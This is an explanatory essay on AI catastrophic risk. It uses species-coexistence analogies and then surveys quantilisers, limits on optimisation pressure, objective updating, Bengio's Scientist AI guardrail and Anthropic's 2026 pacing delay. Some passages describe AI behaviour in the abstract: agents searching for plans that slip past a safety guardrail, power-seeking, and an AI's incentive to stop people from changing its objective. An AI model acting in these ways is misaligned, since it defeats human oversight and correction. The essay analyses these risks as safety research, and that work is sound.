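Species with very unequal capabilities often coexist peacefully. People could probably wipe out honeybees, but instead keep them in hives and protect them from disease, because bees make honey and pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among them. The wolves leave the young monkeys alone and seem to catch more rodents while the monkeys are around. People mostly avoid jellyfish and ignore plankton. On this view, greater capability makes it easier to destroy another species, but also easier to avoid it or cooperate with it, so there is no general reason to expect destruction.

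Communication could make cooperation much easier. Grace has pointed out that people would hire ants for jobs in tiny spaces if they could explain to the ants what they wanted. People and AIs can already explain things to each other, an advantage no animal has had. But this helps only while people have something to offer, which depends on the same economic conditions as any other trade with a powerful AI.

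A weaker species can survive because it is useful and still lose things it would want to keep. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, is extinct. Its domesticated descendants are among the most numerous large animals on Earth, and people decide where they live, when they breed and when they die. If an AI kept people because they were useful, it might well change them or their lives to make them more useful.

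People also protect animals they have no use for. In the early 1980s, only about 250 mountain gorillas lived in Africa's Virunga mountains. With protection from rangers and treatment from vets, that population has since more than doubled. Svenning and colleagues report that European bison have increased more than 160-fold since the early 1960s, and that Europe's wolves have increased more than eighteenfold. Conservation also tends to work. According to Mongabay, Penny Langhammer and colleagues reviewed 665 trials of conservation measures and found that two-thirds had improved biodiversity or slowed its decline.

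So a stronger species can come to care about a weaker one, perhaps more readily as it grows richer, since many of these recoveries have been in wealthy countries. But this concern came far too late to save the mammoths, and it depends on people's tastes. Mountain gorillas are appealing, and tourists pay well to see them, while Grauer's gorillas, which live nearby in eastern Congo, have declined steeply over the same decades. The mountain gorillas' recovery also doesn't solve Russell's problem, because they are doing better as a result of people's decisions and would have no say if people changed their minds.

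### When the stronger species tries to serve the weaker one

Even an AI that did its best to serve people might fail them. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer makes this case in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a series of imaginary memoirs by people whose purpose is to give ants what ants want.

In the first memoir, people build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears. When the ants begin to die of a disease, people don't know what to do, because they have never studied anything beyond the tasks that ants understand. In the next, people are free to act as they like, but they are motivated by the satisfaction of killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore cover much of the land with anteater farms, then release the anteaters beside the ants and spear them, sometimes after an anteater has eaten a lot of ants.

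Other memoirs describe safer arrangements, and these fail too. People allowed only to do familiar jobs identify the fungus that is killing the ants but do nothing about it. People allowed only to give information can tell the ants where to find food but cannot explain infection. People allowed only to take actions that ants would recognise can lead sick ants away from the colony but cannot use an antifungal drug. In a later memoir, people treat the anthill as sacred and fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect it, so no ant ever leaves Earth. In the last, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything people do. After some controversy, it decides to send a few of them travelling at nearly the speed of light.

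Conitzer concludes that an AI as far beyond people as people are beyond ants would face choices that human concepts could not help it make. This would be true even if the AI were entirely loyal.

Some of the failures are more serious than others. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than if there had been no people. In the other memoirs, people mainly fail to help as much as they could have. In Neth's terms, the ideal proxy loss is large but the actual proxy loss may be zero. The analogy is least convincing about disease, since people already know what an infection is and could ask an AI for a cure. Conitzer doubts that people could understand everything important, even with enough help, partly because a century of work on quantum physics has not given them a good intuitive grasp of it. His story gives good reason to think that an AI might handle humanity's distant future badly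 while following its instructions, but weaker reason to expect that a loyal AI would let people die.

### How people and AI differ from animals and humans

The most important difference in people's favour is that they design and train AI, whereas gorillas had no influence over how humans evolved. Conitzer himself calls the gorilla analogy "very much broken" on this point. People can test an AI, change its objective and decide not to build the next one. How much this protects them depends on whether developers can reliably give an AI the objective they intend.

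People can also see danger coming, and they can pass laws, bargain and prepare. The great auks could not count how many of them were left or ask the hunters to stop. Foresight is less useful if people cannot agree on what to do, but no other species has been able to plan against its own extinction.

There are also more people than there ever were great auks, and people live almost everywhere. Wiens and Saban found that 76 per cent of the extinct genera had lived only on islands, where a species has nowhere to retreat to and often no experience of predators. Humanity is more like a widespread continental species, which is much harder to eliminate. However, if an AI could act anywhere in the world, people might have nowhere to retreat to either.

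Other differences make people's position worse than that of the animals humans have driven extinct. Humans breathe the same air as other mammals and need fertile soil, fresh water and a tolerable climate, so even entirely selfish people have reasons to limit the damage they do to the environment. A machine needs electricity and cooling, but not food or oxygen. An AI that could maintain its own hardware might therefore keep changing the environment long after people could no longer live in it.

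An AI could also change much faster than human hunters did. Australia and the Americas lost a larger share of their large mammals than Africa and southern Asia. One explanation is that animals in the latter regions adapted to early humans over a very long time, as hunting gradually became more effective, though Svenning and colleagues say it is unclear what form the adaptation took. The worst losses came where skilled hunters arrived suddenly. If the same holds for AI, a slow increase in capability would be much safer than a sudden jump, because laws and institutions would have time to adapt.

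### Possibility and likelihood

A probability based on the share of species that did not survive would depend almost entirely on which species one counts. The table uses figures from Wiens and Saban, from Svenning and colleagues, and from *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, a study of mammal extinctions. The table includes losses from all causes.

| Group | Period | Share that died out |
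|---|---|---|
| Species assessed for the international Red List | Since 1500 | 0.6% |
| All mammal species | Last 126,000 years | 6% |
| Plant-eating land mammals of a tonne or more | Late Quaternary, to the year 1000 | 81% |

Neither the first row nor the last is a natural match for humanity, though people can cite the first to argue that the danger is small and the last to argue that it is large. The Red List includes many species that people hardly affect, such as deep-sea fish. The giant mammals were unusually easy to find, provided a lot of meat and bred slowly.

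Species that survive can also suffer drastic harm. Svenning and colleagues cite a genetic study of 139 living species of large mammals, which found that more than 90 per cent had suffered severe prehistoric declines. About 47 per cent of living mammal species weighing 10 kilograms or more are now vulnerable or endangered. Bengio's conclusion is about drastic harm, with extinction as the extreme case, and human expansion has usually done drastic harm to large animals.

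Better figures would not solve the deeper problem that every row describes the behaviour of the same stronger species. A thousand extinctions caused by humans are closer to one test than to a thousand independent tests of what happens when one kind of agent far surpasses the others. Similarly, someone could learn a lot about one landlord from a thousand of his former tenants, but much less about landlords in general. An AI's character would come from its training instead of from evolving as hunters, so it might be greedier than humans or much kinder.

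The record therefore shows that disaster is possible, but not how likely it is, or even that it is more likely than not. People often feel confident because an AI would have no motive to hurt anyone, but people exterminated *Partula turgida* without any motive to do so. Anyone who expects an AI to leave people unharmed needs a further reason, such as that it will care about them, that it will go on needing them, or that they will be able to stop it.

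## Ways to limit the harm a wrong objective can do

People might also survive a wrong objective if the AI's designers limited how far it could pursue that objective. The designers would then not need a perfect objective, which nobody knows how to write. They could limit how hard the AI optimises, how capable it is, or how long it runs between corrections, or they could build an AI that doesn't pursue goals at all. Each of these restrictions makes the AI less useful, so competing developers have a reason to loosen them.

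### Choosing among the better options

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser* in a 2016 paper. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by its own objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it gets closer to picking the best-scoring action the person might take.

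A quantiliser that keeps only the top fraction q of a trusted distribution of actions makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the trusted actions have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance, however wrong its objective is.

In the million-setting version of the railway junction example from Cross and colleagues, the agent wrongly scores the one crash highest, and a third of the other settings are worth 0.9. A maximiser chooses the crash every time. A quantiliser that treats all settings as equally likely to begin with and uses q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 10,000, which are the crash and 9,999 settings worth 0.9. It causes a crash once in 10,000 attempts and otherwise gets the best result available. With q =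 1/3, its other choices would be just as good and it would crash only three times in a million.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) has a similar result for agents that misread their reward in some states. The agent visits every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. The best threshold is 1 − √c, where c is the share of states with corrupt readings. If one state in 10,000 is corrupt, the threshold is 0.99, and the agent is guaranteed to lose little compared with the best possible behaviour. The guarantee doesn't limit the loss if there are as many corrupt states as states above the threshold.

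### Where the quantiliser's guarantee fails

The bound covers a single choice and can fail when a quantiliser makes many. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, and a person has a 1 per cent chance of taking each, so the person causes the disaster once in a million attempts. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 might rank the dangerous step highest every time, and so always cause the disaster. Designers can avoid this by applying q once to a whole plan, but they would then need a trusted distribution of whole plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilisers behave poorly.

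A quantiliser's safety also depends on its trusted distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) lists quantilisers that sample from a uniform distribution as one of the kinds of decision-maker that tend to seek power. If most of the options that score well involve gaining power, picking one of them at random gives little protection. A distribution based on human behaviour helps because people rarely try to seize control of everything. MIRI makes the same point about the worry that a quantiliser might build a maximiser to do its work. The quantiliser is unlikely to do this if it would be bizarre behaviour under the trusted distribution. But programmers run optimisers every day, so a quantiliser that imitated programmers might build a maximiser too.

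Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when the guarantee holds. Suppose the true value of an action is its proxy score plus a hidden part, and the hidden part of people's own actions averages no worse than −k. If the hidden part is never positive, then

expected true value ≥ expected proxy score − k/q.

With k = 1 and q = 0.1, the hidden loss could be as high as 10, compared with 1 for plain imitation. The quantiliser therefore has a better guarantee only if it raises the proxy score by more than 9.

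If hidden gains can be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Suppose half of people's actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. The average is zero, so the distribution looks safe, but the top tenth of actions by proxy score might all be harmful.

Carey also tested quantilisers in three simulated tasks. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward, but its proxy rewarded leaning forward, so an agent trained to maximise the proxy leaned over and fell. The quantilisers did better than the maximiser in all three tasks, but they did clearly better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and a pinball game, although the pinball game was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. These results are modest evidence that quantilisers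 reduce the damage from a bad proxy, but weak evidence that they are worth using when imitation is available.

The main limit on a quantiliser's usefulness is that it cannot do much that people would almost never do. Suppose researchers would try the plan that cures a disease once in a billion attempts. For the quantiliser to pick that plan reliably, q would have to be about one in a billion. The upper bound on the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster would then be 1,000, which is meaningless because a probability cannot exceed 1. A developer who wanted better results could also reduce q a little at a time. Each reduction would probably seem harmless, because the disasters it made more likely would still be rare.

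### Finding the right amount of capability

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has a more general argument for restraint. As well as proving that a very capable agent needs an impractical amount of information to be safe, Marklund and colleagues prove that a less capable one can be useful with very little. Their agent chooses a probability for each available policy, or way of behaving, so as to maximise

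λ × expected proxy reward − D(P ‖ P₀).

Here P is the agent's distribution over policies, and P₀ is a uniform distribution over the policies that do best on average when chosen without any information. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far P is from P₀. The number λ is the *optimisation pressure*. The agent stays close to P₀ when λ is small and does whatever scores highest when λ is large.

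The theorem, Goldilocks' law, is that for any limit on information above zero, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a better expected result than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that some policies in P₀ sometimes turn out better than others. If they were always equally good, a hint about which to choose would not help.

The solution has the same form as the Boltzmann optimiser at the railway junction, with λ in place of k. If proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, no policy becomes more than e^λ times as likely as it was in P₀, so λ = 4.6 gives a cap of about 100, the same as a quantiliser with q = 0.01. At the junction with a million settings, this gives an expected value of 0.81 and a crash about three times in a million. The quantiliser with q = 1/3 had the same crash rate but a higher expected value, 0.90. This illustrates another of Taylor's results, that quantilising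 gets the highest possible proxy score for a given cap on how much more likely any action can become.

Goldilocks' law does not give developers a way to find λ, and finding it by trial and error could be dangerous. With k = 100, the large junction runs almost perfectly about 94 times in 100, and the trains crash the rest of the time. A developer who tested it ten times would have a better than even chance of seeing no crashes. Gao and colleagues could find the peak in their experiments on reward models because a bad answer did no harm and because they could compare the proxy with a gold score, which nobody has for the real world.

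Companies already limit optimisation in two ways that Marklund and colleagues mention. During reinforcement learning, they often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original version, and they may stop training early. Both methods sacrifice some capability, as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule did. Users can partly undo these limits. Someone who asks a model trained this way for 1,000 answers and keeps the one that scores highest on a flawed test is optimising for that test again.

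### Correcting the objective and limiting side effects

In the incomplete-objective model, harm comes from having the robot optimize one fixed proxy without further human input. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two alternatives, in which the robot keeps everything its objective omits exactly as it was, or people replace the objective as the world changes.

If the robot holds every neglected attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in true utility. This prevents over-optimisation, but it can also prevent the robot from making any gain at all. The recommendation system in the earlier example started with revenue, quality, diversity and well-being at (1, 1, 7, 7), which used its whole budget. If it may not reduce diversity or well-being, it has no budget left to raise revenue or quality, and true utility stays at 16.

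An impact limit is also hard to write down, because it would have to protect many things its designers had not thought of. One proposal is to compare the world with what it would have been if the AI had never existed, and penalise the AI for any large difference. But curing malaria would make a large difference, so a strict penalty would rule out much of what people want from AI.

Updating the objective is not enough on its own either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot may behave in any way that raises its score, people get the best guaranteed outcome by switching it off immediately, because it might otherwise destroy a vast amount of something valuable for a tiny gain. They therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it takes only what it needs from neglected attributes. People can then base the proxy on the attributes that are currently worth most per unit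 of resources. The robot is certain to improve matters for a while, and people change the proxy or stop the robot before the improvement ends.

Together, the two changes make the process converge on the best possible state. At each step, people tell the robot which attribute is worth most per unit of resources and which is worth least, and the robot holds the rest constant. In the recommendation example, the process takes two steps.

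| What the robot may trade | Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| Revenue and well-being | (5, 1, 7, 5) | 18 |
| Quality and diversity | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

The same system with a fixed proxy of revenue and quality ended at 14.1. But this approach requires the designers to include well-being, which they had left out because it was extremely hard to measure. People need to know what they care about now and notice when it changes, though they don't need one objective that is right for all time.

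They also need enough time. If a recommendation system takes ten weeks to get from (1, 1, 7, 7) to its peak, designers who check it every week can stop it close to the best point. If a faster system reaches (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) in a day, the first weekly check comes too late. The theorem requires that the robot move slowly compared with the time between checks, which becomes harder to ensure as AI gets faster. Checking more often costs money, and a company that waits for human approval will adapt more slowly than a rival that does not.

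Most importantly, correcting the objective over time works only if people can still change it. In the model, the off-switch always works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that designers would have to make sure the robot does not stop people from adjusting its objective, and a capable AI has an instrumental reason to do so. These results are therefore a strong answer to over-optimisation by an AI that people control, but they assume that people keep that control, which premises 3 to 5 call into question.

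Marklund and colleagues also favour updating the objective. People could give feedback as they watch the agent, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn more from its surroundings about what people want. The researchers leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### An AI that answers questions

Bengio and colleagues propose building AI that does not pursue goals at all. Their *Scientist AI* would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If a doctor asked how likely a drug is to damage the liver, the system would estimate the chance and give the reasoning behind the estimate, but it would not try to bring about any result.

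Predictions can still influence events. A forecast that a candidate will lose an election might come true because it discourages the candidate's supporters from voting. A system that learned to exploit this could become an agent without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train the system on an objective that does not depend on the system's real-world effects. They would also have it make some predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence.

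The training objective has a single best solution, which is the correct probabilities given the data and the system's starting assumptions. More computing power makes training more likely to come close to that solution, whereas a reward maximiser may use the extra power to find better ways of exploiting its reward. But the proposed guarantee is *asymptotic*, meaning that it holds only in the limit as computing power grows. A real system would have finite computing power and could be badly wrong in ways nobody had measured. The 2025 paper sets out a research plan, so it is better evidence that the idea is coherent than that it works.

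A question-answering system is less useful than an agent for tasks such as running a warehouse or writing software overnight. It could still help scientists choose experiments, because it can estimate what each one would reveal. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and software would block the action if the estimate exceeded a threshold.

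The threshold would have to depend on how often the agent acts. If agents perform a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, they will cause about one serious accident a day on average. An agent might also search for plans that the guardrail misjudges. If the guardrail approves one in 1,000 harmful plans, an agent that submits 1,000 independent harmful plans has about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through. The agent is then optimising against the guardrail's estimates, which are a proxy for safety.

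The limit is also easy to remove. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could ask the system how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The person and the system would together be an agent, and a program could replace the person. The commercial incentive to remove the limit is very strong. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth around 10 quadrillion dollars, and they expect competition to favour AI that acts more independently. They think only global coordination can solve this problem, but they hope countries would agree on restrictions more easily if a safer kind of AI already provided many of the benefits.

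### Slowing capability on purpose

Developers can also limit capability by waiting before they build a stronger system. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment.

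Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Both can be right, because the delay could use up a good part of any lead Anthropic has, but its rivals would not have to delay, so the date when somebody builds a dangerous system may hardly change.

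Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and Amodei proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, both less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing might add. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

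The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks any such slowdown is too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. They disagree partly about how long alignment research will take, which can't be determined from the forecasts of delay.

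Many people who build these systems also doubt that one company can do much alone. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. Under a shared limit, no company would lose customers by complying. But each would still gain by secretly breaking the limit, so the others would need some way to check.
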